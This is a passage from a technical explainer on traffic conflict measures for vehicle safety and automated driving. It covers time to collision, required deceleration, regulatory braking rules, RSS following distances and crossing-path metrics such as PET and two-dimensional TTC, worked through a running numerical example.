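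Both totals grow with the length of the recording, so a fair comparison between drives divides them by driving time. Like time to collision itself, they also do not register tailgating when both vehicles travel at the same constant speed, even if it lasts an hour.

### What a TTC of 1 to 2.5 seconds means

The best-known threshold comes from the Swedish technique, which at first classed a conflict at an urban junction as serious if TTC was below 1.5 s when a road user started to take evasive action. Davis and colleagues report that this definition produced estimates on the order of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts.

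*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that TTC values between about 1.0 and 2.5 s are ambiguous. Researchers have not agreed at what TTC danger begins, and many events below 1.5 s end safely. It concludes that counts of low TTC can rank situations by severity but can't give the absolute risk of a crash. *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* likewise found that thresholds vary with the traffic environment and the application.

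Much of the disagreement goes away once the closing speed comes in. A driver who needs a reaction time r and then brakes at rate b can avoid a vehicle ahead that keeps its speed only if

TTC ≥ r + closing speed / (2b).

With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 8 m/s², the smallest TTC at which braking can still prevent a collision is just over 1 s when the vehicles are closing at walking pace, 1.5 s at 8 m/s and 2.5 s at 24 m/s. These values cover almost exactly the disputed range. A TTC of 2 s leaves ample time to brake in a slow queue, but too little for a car approaching stationary traffic at motorway speed.

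The Swedish researchers' threshold for urban junctions didn't carry over to rural ones, where vehicles are faster, and Svensson and Hydén eventually graded severity by time to collision divided by closing speed. Davis and colleagues point out that this ratio is inversely proportional to the deceleration needed to stop in time.

The point at which TTC is measured also matters. In the Swedish technique the road user has already reacted, so a TTC of 1.5 s is all available for braking, and at 8 m/s² that is enough for closing speeds up to 24 m/s. A warning at 1.5 s leaves only half a second for braking after a one-second reaction, which is enough for closing speeds up to 8 m/s. The same 1.5 s threshold is therefore much less cautious in a warning system than in the Swedish technique.

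The threshold can instead vary with the situation. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) compares TTC with a required time, which is the sum of the reaction time, a braking term (the closing speed divided by the available deceleration) and a margin for uncertainty. A neural network can adjust the typical required time by up to a factor of two in either direction. The braking term is twice what the inequality above requires, so the rule is cautious, whether or not that was intended. It still seems a better starting point than any fixed number of seconds.

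### How far ahead the forecast holds

According to Islam and Das, Chen and colleagues (2024) found, using vehicle trajectories recorded before crashes, that TTC performed worse when the prediction horizon exceeded about two seconds. Simple arithmetic makes that threshold plausible. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, steady braking at 0.8 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision that is 5 s away, and a driver gets roughly that much by lifting off the accelerator. At 2 s it takes 2 m/s², which is ordinary braking, and at 1 s it takes 4 m/s². Drivers slow down gently all the time, often without noticing any danger, so a five-second forecast often fails, while a one-second forecast fails only if somebody brakes hard or swerves.

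A forecaster with access to the driving software's plan can do better than assume constant speeds. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking et al., 2026) does this in the simulator CARLA, as part of a method for retraining a driving policy on its own mistakes. It uses a kinematic rollout, a small step-by-step simulation in which the ego vehicle follows the policy's planned path and target speed. The rollout applies the same steering and speed control as the actual run, with a simplified model of how a car turns, and assumes that other road users keep their current control inputs. It looks 2 s ahead in most cases and 1.1 s ahead during lane changes, and predicts a collision when the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another.

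Zhong and colleagues compared the rollout's predicted time to impact with the actual time in 5,362 moments from the last 2 s before collisions. The mean error was 0.18 s and the correlation was 0.84. Always guessing 1 s would give a mean error of 0.5 s if the moments were spread evenly over the 2 s. The rollout tended to predict impact slightly early, perhaps because it represents vehicles as boxes while CARLA detects contact between their detailed shapes.

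The test is easy, however. Zhong and colleagues included only moments that came before a real collision and at which the rollout also predicted one, so missed collisions and false alarms could not count against the rollout. The result shows that the rollout times a collision well when it correctly predicts one.

A separate comparison in the same paper does cover false alarms, for two triggers that could hand control to a stronger driving program. One fires when constant-speed TTC predicts a collision. The other uses the rollout. Under imminent risk or after repeated confirmation, it fires if normal emergency braking would not prevent the collision but another maneuver would. It also fires, as a last resort, when no maneuver would work. Neither trigger handed over control, so the driving was identical for both. Zhong and colleagues recorded when each trigger first fired in every episode.

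| Trigger | Fired within 2 s of the collision | Fired earlier than that | Never fired | Fired in episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed TTC | 138 of 276 | 133 of 276 | 5 of 276 | 416 of 699 |
| Rollout-based | 180 of 276 | 40 of 276 | 56 of 276 | 204 of 699 |

Zhong and colleagues report a precision of 0.51 for constant-speed TTC and 0.82 for the rollout-based trigger, but these figures leave out the episodes without a collision. If triggers in those episodes also count as errors, precision falls to 138 / 687 = 0.20 for constant-speed TTC and 180 / 424 = 0.42 for the rollout-based trigger. The rollout-based trigger is about twice as precise, but it missed a fifth of the collisions, while constant-speed TTC missed only 2%. Some of the missed collisions were contacts with things like open car doors that stuck out beyond the bounding boxes.

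Waiting for a more certain forecast reduces the chance of avoiding a collision. In the same work, an expert driving program received exact data on the road users in the policy's view and proposed a plan for each moment before a collision. In the rollout, 95.4% of the plans proposed 1.6 to 2.0 s before impact avoided the collision, compared with only 58.0% of those proposed in the last 0.4 s.

### TTC in the scores of driving software

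Benchmarks for driving software also use TTC, because the collision rate alone is a crude measure. A policy that never moves has no collisions, and two policies without collisions look equally safe even if one repeatedly came within half a second of hitting another car.

nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software built on recorded real-world driving, handles this with a combined score. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the closed-loop score blends progress, comfort and minimum TTC into one value, and any collision that is the ego vehicle's fault sets the whole score to zero. Suppose, with equal weights for simplicity, that a planner earns 0.9 for progress, 1.0 for comfort and 0.5 for TTC. Its score is 0.8. If it also bumps a parked car at walking pace, the score is 0, and a planner that causes a crash at 100 km/h gets 0 as well.

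Luo and colleagues criticize this because any violation makes the safety judgment pass or fail. The zero is defensible, since smooth driving should not make up for a crash. The larger concern is drives without a collision, where minimum TTC is the part of the blend that measures danger from other road users. A planner that follows 10 m behind another car, both at 30 m/s, loses nothing on TTC until that car brakes. A planner with ten close calls can also have the same minimum TTC as a planner with one, although their TET or TIT would differ.

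Developers can also use TTC to find gaps in a policy's training data. Zhong and colleagues compared the training data of SimLingo, a policy that drives from a front camera, with its driving on Bench2Drive. Very low TTCs were much more common in its driving than in the training data, so it often got into situations it had not learned to handle. Among moments with a TTC of 2 s or less, the share at 0.1 s or less fell by 45% after they retrained the policy. A collision is almost certain at 0.1 s, so this share reflects collisions more than near misses.

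## Required braking and safe following distance

TTC gives the time left before a collision but not how hard the vehicle must brake to prevent it. Required deceleration, which traffic engineers also call the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), is the constant braking rate that would just avoid contact.

### From closing speed to braking

Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps its speed and the ego vehicle starts braking now at a constant rate b. The closing speed Δv falls to zero after Δv/b seconds. It averages Δv/2 over that time, so the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2b). The vehicles just avoid contact if this equals the whole gap, which gives

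required deceleration = Δv² / (2 × gap).

In the running example, a car at 20 m/s follows 40 m behind one at 12 m/s, so the required deceleration is 8² / (2 × 40) = 0.8 m/s². The formula is equivalent to Δv / (2 × TTC). At a TTC of 2 s, the required deceleration is therefore 1 m/s² for a closing speed of 4 m/s and 6 m/s² for a closing speed of 24 m/s. If the car in the example keeps closing at 8 m/s, the required deceleration doubles each time the gap halves, to 1.6 m/s² at 20 m, 3.2 m/s² at 10 m and 6.4 m/s² at 5 m.

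Some papers leave out the factor 2. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, by Lu and colleagues, prints the formula as Δv²/gap, which gives 1.6 m/s² in the running example. A car braking that hard would match speeds with 20 m to spare. Anyone copying a threshold from one paper into another should check which version of the formula each uses.

The formula also assumes that braking starts at once. With a reaction time r, the gap first shrinks by Δv × r, so the required deceleration becomes Δv² / (2 × (gap − Δv × r)), or 1.0 m/s² in the example for r = 1 s. A variant called deceleration to safety time leaves some distance between the vehicles. If the ego vehicle has to end up one second behind the other car, it can't use 12 m of the gap for braking and must decelerate at 1.1 m/s².

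### When the vehicle ahead is braking

If the initial gap and speeds are the same as in the 0.8 m/s² case but the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s², that vehicle stops after 3 s and 18 m. The ego vehicle then has 40 + 18 = 58 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it must decelerate at 20² / (2 × 58) = 3.4 m/s² if it starts braking at once. If the driver takes a second to react, the car covers 20 m first, and the required deceleration over the remaining 38 m rises to 5.3 m/s².

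A common shortcut adds the deceleration of the vehicle ahead to the constant-speed result, giving 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 m/s². This is correct only if the two vehicles reach the same speed before the vehicle ahead stops. Reaching the same speed takes twice the TTC, which is 10 s here, but the vehicle ahead stops after 3 s, so the shortcut overstates the required deceleration by 1.4 m/s².

### The last moment to brake or steer

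Time-to-brake is how long the ego vehicle can wait and still avoid the collision by braking as hard as it can. At a maximum of 8 m/s², a closing speed of 8 m/s takes 4 m to remove. The gap shrinks from 40 m to 4 m in 4.5 s, so time-to-brake is 4.5 s. In general,

time-to-brake = TTC − Δv / (2 × maximum braking).

On ice, where a car may decelerate at only 1 m/s², time-to-brake in the same situation is 1 s, so a driver who needs a second to react would have to notice the danger immediately. A negative time-to-brake means that braking alone can no longer prevent the collision.

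*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) lists severity bands for several of these quantities. A time-to-brake above 1 s counts as safe and one below 0.4 s as imminent danger. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the maximum the car can achieve. A value below 0.4 counts as safe, and above 1 braking is no longer enough. In the running example, the brake threat number is 0.1 on dry asphalt and 0.8 on ice.

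Swerving to avoid a collision also has a deadline. To pass another car with half a meter of clearance, the ego vehicle has to move sideways by about 2.3 m if both cars are 1.8 m wide. At a sideways acceleration a this takes √(2 × 2.3 / a) seconds, or just under 1 s at 5 m/s², the limit that Kaul and colleagues use. This time does not depend on the closing speed Δv. Braking at 8 m/s² has to start Δv/16 seconds before impact, so the two deadlines are the same at a closing speed of about 15 m/s. Below that speed the car can brake later than it can swerve and still avoid a collision, while above it a swerve may still work when it is too late to brake, provided that the next lane is empty.

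### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) uses required braking to set legal duties for automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input, on roads that separate the two directions of traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation. The original text, which took effect on 22 January 2021, limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the amended version in force since January 2023 covers speeds up to 130 km/h.

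The regulation's best-known formula concerns cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The original text requires the system to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in and keeps its speed if, at the moment of intrusion,

TTC > Δv / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

This is the condition from the section on TTC for avoiding a collision by braking, with a reaction time of 0.35 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s². It follows from setting the required deceleration after the reaction time to 6 m/s². The 0.35 s presumably covers detecting the other vehicle and building up brake pressure.

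At a closing speed of 8 m/s the threshold is 1.0 s, or a gap of about 8 m. At 20 m/s it is 2.0 s, or 40 m.

The system still has some responsibility in a cut-in below the threshold. The amended text gives it a general duty to cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The text also requires the system to anticipate cut-ins, so it should ease off when a neighboring car starts to drift into its lane.

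The same text defines "imminent collision risk" as a situation that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot resolve, and it allows the system's emergency maneuver only in such situations. In the running example, when the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs to brake at 3.4 m/s², so the risk is not yet imminent in the legal sense. If the ego vehicle has not reacted one second later, it needs to brake at 5.3 m/s² and the risk is imminent.

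Later amendments have mostly dealt with other matters. An entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, titled *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), describes an adopted change that allows lane changes only on roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

### Warning first, braking second

Forward collision warning has to start earlier than automatic braking because the driver needs time to react. The table gives the TTC at which each has to start if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. The warning column assumes a driver who reacts in 1.3 s and then brakes at 4 m/s².

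| Closing speed | Warning to the driver | Automatic braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s | Last moment for braking at 8 m/s² | Last moment for a swerve at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 2.3 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| 20 m/s | 3.8 s | 2.0 s | 1.3 s | 1.0 s |
| 30 m/s | 5.1 s | 2.9 s | 1.9 s | 1.0 s |

At a closing speed of 30 m/s, as when a car on a motorway approaches a stationary queue, the warning has to sound about 150 m away. Many drivers would still be planning to slow down or change lanes themselves at that distance, so a warning early enough for an inattentive driver will annoy an attentive one. The problem is worse for automatic braking because it has to start 2.9 s before impact, when the driver can still steer around the obstacle for almost two more seconds.

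Carmakers deal with this by matching the intervention to the certainty of the forecast. A warning light or sound comes first because it does little harm if it is unnecessary. Some cars follow it with a short jolt or partial braking, which alerts the driver and removes some speed. Full braking comes last, when the required deceleration is close to the most the car can achieve and the driver has still not acted. It requires a much higher probability of a crash than a warning does, because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a collision from behind.

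As adopted, UN Regulation No. 152 on automatic emergency braking in cars requires a warning at least 0.8 s before emergency braking begins, if the system can anticipate the collision in time, and then a braking demand of at least 5 m/s². People take 1 to 1.3 s on average to respond, so with a warning at the legal minimum, the car would usually start braking before the driver does.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in 2024. It requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that avoids contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The system must also apply the brakes at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and detect pedestrians by day and by night. The rule as issued gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to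 comply. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 m to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.7 s before it would hit the vehicle at constant speed, and earlier if the brakes take time to build up or the road is wet.

Many provisions in existing rules assume a human driver. In January 2026 a United Nations working party considered amendments to adapt eleven regulations, including Nos. 152 and 157, to vehicles with automated driving systems, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

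### A following distance for the worst case

Required deceleration, like TTC, does not detect tailgating when both vehicles are travelling at the same steady speed. A rule for following distance has to allow for what the vehicle ahead might do next.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a rule as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS is a mathematical reading of the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its following distance has to be long enough for this sequence to end without contact. The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at b_max. The ego vehicle accelerates at a_max throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at no less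 than a modest rate b_min until it stops. If v_r is the speed of the ego vehicle and v_f the speed of the vehicle ahead,

safe distance = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers.

With a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, the safe following distance in the running example is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 9 = 72.5 m. The actual gap is only 40 m, so the situation counts as dangerous, although TTC is a comfortable 5 s and braking at 0.8 m/s² would resolve it. The ego vehicle would have to slow to 14.4 m/s for a gap of 40 m to be safe.

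RSS also prescribes how the ego vehicle must respond to an unsafe distance. During the first second, it may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If it holds its speed for the first second and the vehicle ahead never brakes, it then has to brake for 2.25 s. By then it has slowed to 11 m/s, which is slower than the vehicle ahead, and the gap is 24 m.

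The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions has two steps. First, because the ego vehicle brakes more gently than the vehicle ahead, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so comparing the two stopping points is enough. Second, the distance must become unsafe before any collision can happen. The response begins at that moment, and the definition of the safe distance guarantees that it prevents the collision. The argument applies to each neighboring vehicle separately, so a car in traffic can calculate an acceleration limit for each neighbor and obey the strictest.

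When two cars approach head-on in the same lane, the safe distance between them is the sum of the distances each needs to stop. For cars travelling at 20 and 12 m/s that both brake at 4 m/s², it is 119 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) builds formal models of the same-direction and head-on cases and states a safety theorem for each.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The obvious objection to RSS is that it requires longer gaps than drivers keep in practice. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the settings above require 103 m, or a headway of 3.4 s, whereas the two-second rule requires 60 m. Such gaps would reduce the capacity of a busy motorway. Other drivers would also move into them, and each cut-in would create a new dangerous situation in which the car would have to brake.

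Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this. They wanted a rule that did not make driving overly defensive, and left the parameters open for regulators to set reasonable values. The parameters can reflect a shorter response time and harder braking for automated cars than for human drivers. With a response time of 0.5 s and 8 m/s² of guaranteed braking, the safe distance in the running example drops to 29 m, so the 40 m gap counts as safe. The same settings at 30 m/s give only 19 m, a headway of 0.6 s, which most passengers would call tailgating. Most of the safety judgment therefore lies in choosing the parameter values.

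A second objection is that the guarantee no longer holds when the assumptions fail. If the vehicle ahead runs into a stationary truck, it stops much faster than any brakes could stop it, and the 9 m that RSS subtracts for its stopping distance is no longer available. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. Raising b_max covers more such cases, but in the limit the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would not allow a normal flow of traffic. In this example, the car can still stop in time if it reacts within a second without accelerating and then brakes at 8 m/s², because it needs 45 m, well within the 72.5 m that RSS requires.

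RSS is also a poor alarm. A driver who follows the two-second rule at 30 m/s is 43 m closer than RSS allows for the whole journey, yet almost none of that time precedes a crash. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues meant RSS to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision, and they accept that other drivers can still hit it. A limit that the planner always respects suits that purpose better than a warning. They argue for a formal rule because showing safety from mileage alone would take too much driving. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes one fatality per billion hours, and a change to the software would mean starting again.

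### What each measure assumes

The same pair of cars can look safe or dangerous depending on what a measure assumes about the two drivers. The table applies several measures to the running example.

| Measure | Vehicle ahead | Ego vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed | Contact in 5 s |
| Required deceleration | Keeps its speed | Brakes at once at a constant rate | 0.8 m/s² |
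| Modified TTC | Keeps its acceleration | Keeps its acceleration | 5 s, or 2.9 s if the vehicle ahead is braking at 4 m/s² |
| UN Regulation 157 cut-in rule | Keeps its speed | Brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s | Avoidable, since 5 s exceeds 1.0 s |
| Potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD) | Brakes at 3.4 m/s² to a stop | Reacts for 1 s, then brakes at 3.4 m/s² to a stop | Stops 17.6 m too late |
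| RSS distance | Brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop | Accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² to a stop | 32.5 m too close |

PICUD depends heavily on the assumed braking rate. If both cars brake at 8 m/s² instead of 3.4 m/s², the ego vehicle stops 4 m behind the car ahead.

In the NHTSA-funded *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) sorted 33 published measures in this way. Twenty-two predict motion from assumptions about the two vehicles, and seven of those assume worst-case behavior by the vehicle ahead. Singh and colleagues stress that any guarantee from such a measure holds only under its assumptions.

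They then compared the measures on recordings of ordinary German motorway traffic, which contained no collisions, and of test-track runs of driver-assistance systems, which included 117. For each pair of moments, they checked whether two measures agreed on which was riskier. The average agreement across all pairs of measures was 65%, which is weak, since two random rankings without ties would agree half the time. Even TTC and modified TTC, which differ only in how they treat acceleration, agreed on just 67% of pairs of moments. Researchers often support a new measure by showing that it matches an established one, but these results make that poor evidence, because another established measure might disagree.

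### Six measures on the same near misses

Agreement between measures does not show which of them is right. Lu and colleagues compared six measures on 84 near misses and one crash from the 100-Car Study, all rear-end conflicts in which the driver braked and did not steer. A clustering algorithm split these events by braking profile into 28 high-risk events, with harder and more sudden braking, and 57 lower-risk ones. Lu and colleagues then set each measure's threshold or parameters so that it caught all 28 high-risk events.

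Three of the six measures were TTC, required deceleration and PICUD. Another, the probabilistic driving risk field, treats the other vehicle's acceleration as random and calculates how likely the two vehicles are to overlap at one future moment, here 1.5 s ahead. The last two are "fuzzy" measures, which run from 0, when gentle braking at 1 m/s² would be enough, to 1, when even 6.8 m/s² would not. The proactive version assumes the vehicle ahead brakes fully, and the critical version assumes it keeps its speed.

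| Measure | Warning when | False alarms in 57 lower-risk events | Precision | Mean time from first warning to end of recording | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Below 4.5 s | 50 | 0.36 | 5.2 s | No warning |
| Driving risk field | Above 0.3 | 50 | 0.36 | 6.7 s | No warning |
| Required deceleration, without the factor 2 | Above 0.35 m/s² | 52 | 0.35 | 8.8 s | Warning |
| Critical fuzzy measure | Above 0.01 | 53 | 0.35 | 10.9 s | No warning |
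| PICUD | Below 0 m | 55 | 0.34 | 14.0 s | Warning |
| Proactive fuzzy measure | Above 0.9 | 54 | 0.34 | 14.6 s | Warning |

Applying the calibrated settings to the running example, as the last column does, splits the measures three against three.

None of the six measures separated the two groups well. The best measures reached a precision of 0.36, while a device that warned in all 85 events would have a precision of 28 / 85 = 0.33. Much of this is due to one tailgating event, in which two vehicles were travelling fast at nearly the same speed. TTC and required deceleration could detect the danger only with extreme thresholds. The 0.35 m/s² threshold in the table corresponds to 0.18 m/s² with the correct formula, which is less than the deceleration of a coasting car. Requiring every measure to catch every high-risk event made the comparison fair, but it meant that the thresholds for the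 whole data set depended on this one event.

The risk labels are an imperfect measure of danger because they reflect how hard the driver braked. Drivers often brake harder than they need to, and some "false alarms" may have been real dangers that a calm driver handled smoothly. All 85 events were conflicts, so the figures don't show how often the measures would trigger an alarm in ordinary driving.

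The timeliness ranking should also be read with caution. For near misses, Lu and colleagues counted the time from the first warning to the end of the recording, so a measure scored better for warning earlier even if the danger had not yet begun. The proactive fuzzy measure ranked first, and it also warned in 82 of the 85 events.

The measures are similarly robust to errors in the closing speed. The team added 2,310 sets of such errors and recorded the average change in each measure's F1-score, which combines precision and recall. The change was largest for TTC, at 0.019, and smallest for the driving risk field, at 0.004. All the changes are tiny, partly because errors rarely alter the output of a measure that warns almost every time. The result for TTC and required deceleration still makes sense, since both depend directly on the closing speed and required deceleration squares it.

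The driving risk field took 3.2 s to compute, against 0.23 ms for TTC. The paper describes these figures once as the time for all events together and once as the time per step. The first reading is far more plausible, because one division takes a modern processor less than 0.23 ms. If so, the slowest measure takes about 0.1 ms per step, which is fast enough for a car.

The comparison supports keeping a separate rule for short headways, because a single threshold loose enough to cover both kinds of danger triggers alarms nearly everywhere.

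### Scoring perception errors by the braking they cause

Required braking can also rank the errors of a self-driving car's perception system, the software that detects surrounding objects. Standard detection scores penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. Kaul and colleagues measure each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision, assuming a response time of 0.3 s.

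The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration the ego vehicle would have needed at any moment while the software missed it, capped at 10 m/s². The score for a phantom object, which the software reports although it does not exist, measures unnecessary braking and equals the average required deceleration multiplied by the time the phantom lasted. A third score, used for both kinds of error, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

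One phantom in the data stayed about 20 m ahead of a car driving at 8 m/s for 19 s. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², and the time to collision stayed between 3 and 7 s, so neither value would have looked alarming at any single moment. However, the accumulated score was 7.2 m/s, nearly the car's whole speed. In another scene, the software missed a vehicle ahead for 38 frames. The braking score hit the 10 m/s² limit, but steering gently, at 0.5 m/s², would have been enough to avoid the vehicle.

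Kaul and colleagues scored three perception systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of recorded driving with labeled objects. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. For cars in nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but less unnecessary braking in total, because its phantoms were briefer or required less braking. On Argoverse 2 the order of the two reversed. The third system, BEVFusion, which combines camera and laser data, caused about a tenth of AB3DMOT's unnecessary braking on nuScenes, but it missed more cars, and its total for missed cars was the highest of the three. Part of that contrast may come from using one confidence cutoff for all three systems, which makes some report objects less readily than others.

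The unnecessary-braking score can exceed the speed a car would actually lose by braking. Its highest value was 200 m/s (720 km/h), because the recorded car never slows down in response to the phantom and the required braking keeps adding up. The calculation also averages the required braking over only the moments when it is above zero, then multiplies that average by the phantom's full lifetime. A phantom that lasts 10 s and requires braking at 2 m/s² for 1 s would score 20 m/s, although that braking would reduce the car's speed by only 2 m/s.

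The larger problem is deciding which objects are in the way. Kaul and colleagues first check whether the ego vehicle and the object could meet, given generous limits on acceleration and steering and ignoring lanes and road layout. About 90% of the missed cars with critical scores in nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. A stricter check, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and tests whether their outlines overlap, kept only about 2% of the missed objects and 1% of the phantoms, but it can overlook collisions that a later turn would cause. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look and advise against using them to certify that a system is safe.

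## Measures for crossing and merging paths

The formulas so far use the gap between cars in the same lane. At a junction there is often no such gap, because the cars approach the same patch of road on different paths.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 5 m long, travels at 10 m/s and is 30 m from a crossing zone, the 2 m wide strip of its lane that another car is about to cross. Its front enters the zone after 3.0 s and its rear leaves after (30 + 2 + 5) / 10 = 3.7 s. The other car approaches from the side, with its front 28 m from the zone. At 8 m/s, it enters after 3.5 s and hits the side of the ego vehicle near the rear. At 7 m/s, it enters after 4.0 s and passes behind the ego vehicle, which left the zone 0.3 s earlier.

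A difference of 1 m/s therefore changes whether the cars collide. If the other car is also 5 m long and both cars are 2 m wide, every steady speed between about 7.6 and 11.7 m/s leads to a collision, and at higher speeds the other car crosses in front. An error of 1 m/s is easy to make because radar directly measures only the speed along its line of sight, and software has to estimate the rest of a crossing car's speed from successive positions.

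One-dimensional TTC fails in this example however one applies it. The ego vehicle's lane is clear until the moment of impact, so TTC along the lane is infinite. The straight-line distance between the cars, about 41 m, shrinks at 12.8 m/s in the collision and 12.1 m/s in the miss. The resulting TTCs are 3.2 s and 3.4 s, a difference that barely distinguishes the collision from the miss. Treating the cars as moving points also fails, because their centers reach the middle of the zone after 3.35 s and 3.94 s in the collision case, so the points never meet although the cars do. The forecast must be based on whether the cars' outlines will overlap at any time.

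### The time between one road user and the next

The 0.3 s in the near miss is the post-encroachment time (PET), which goes back to Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*:

PET = time the second road user enters the zone − time the first road user leaves it.

Analysts read both times from a recording, so PET needs no assumption about how the road users will move, but it is known too late to serve as a warning. *Post Encroachment Time (PET)*, an entry in an online catalogue of such measures, notes that PET is undefined if both road users are in the zone at once, as they are when the other car drives at 8 m/s. PET also depends on where the analyst draws the zone. Widening the zone from the width of the cars to the full width of two 3.5 m lanes lowers PET in the near miss from 0.3 s to 0.1 s.

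PET also includes whatever the second road user did after the danger had passed. *Modified-Emergency Index (MEI)* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,548 recorded conflicts between automated vehicles and other road users. In one, an automated vehicle and a car from its right were briefly on course to collide in just over a second. The automated vehicle cleared the junction, and the other car then waited before entering the zone where their paths crossed, so PET was 8.2 s, which looks safe. In another, a pedestrian walking at a steady pace entered the zone 0.9 s after the automated vehicle had left it. That PET was among the lowest 1% in the data, yet the pedestrian was never in danger.

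Time advantage is the forecast version of PET. It is the predicted entry time of the second road user minus the predicted exit time of the first, assuming both keep their present speeds and paths. Laureshyn, Svensson and Hydén, in *Evaluation of traffic safety, based on micro-level behavioural data*, proposed a set of indicators that can describe an encounter continuously even when the road users move on or off a collision course. Time advantage can do this. In the example with the other car at 7 m/s, time advantage starts at 0.3 s. If that car speeds up to 8 m/s after one second, it will reach the zone 3.6 s from the start, before the ego vehicle has left, and time advantage falls to zero.

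A low time advantage does not show how soon the road users will meet. A predicted margin of 0.3 s is alarming when the zone is 3 s away but almost meaningless when it is 30 s away, because either driver will probably change speed enough in the meantime to alter it. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, found that time advantage tends to fall to almost zero in crossings even when the risk is low, and left it out of their main comparison for that reason.

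### The time until two outlines touch

Two-dimensional TTC is the time until the outlines of two road users first overlap if both keep their speeds and headings. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) introduced a simple formula for it, which calculates when the lengthwise gap between the vehicles will close and checks whether they will also overlap sideways at that moment. The formula then does the same with the directions swapped and takes the smaller of the times at which the vehicles overlap in both directions.

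If the other car travels at 8 m/s, the lengthwise gap closes after 3.0 s, but the car is then still 4 m short of the ego vehicle's path. The sideways gap closes after 3.5 s, while the ego vehicle is still in the zone where the paths cross, so the two-dimensional time to collision (TTC) is 3.5 s. If the other car travels at 7 m/s, the sideways gap closes after 4.0 s, when the ego vehicle has already left the zone. Neither time gives a collision, so the two-dimensional TTC is infinite.

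That calculation uses the other car's true orientation. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* that the original formula assumes both vehicles point the same way. This is reasonable for a gradual lane change on a motorway. At a junction, it effectively turns the crossing car 90 degrees about its center, which delays the predicted contact in the example from 3.5 s to 3.7 s. Behera and colleagues correct the formula by converting the other vehicle's speed and dimensions into the coordinates of the vehicle behind.

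A program can also step both rectangles forward in time, as in the rollout that Zhong and colleagues used, and check for overlap at any angle. Two rectangles overlap unless a straight line fits between them, and only lines parallel to their sides need checking. Another method shrinks one vehicle to a point and enlarges the other by the first one's dimensions. Two 5 m by 2 m cars at right angles become a point and a 7 m by 7 m square. The point's path clips a corner of the square at 8 m/s but misses it at 7 m/s.

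Two-dimensional TTC does not account for how close a conflict is to being resolved. In a junction merge analyzed by Cheng and colleagues (2026), one driver braked to let the other go first. Two-dimensional TTC fell as the cars drew closer, reaching a minimum of 1.64 s, when an extra 0.07 m/s² of relative acceleration would have prevented a collision. It then jumped to infinity. A warning set at 2 s would have sounded when the drivers had almost resolved the conflict.

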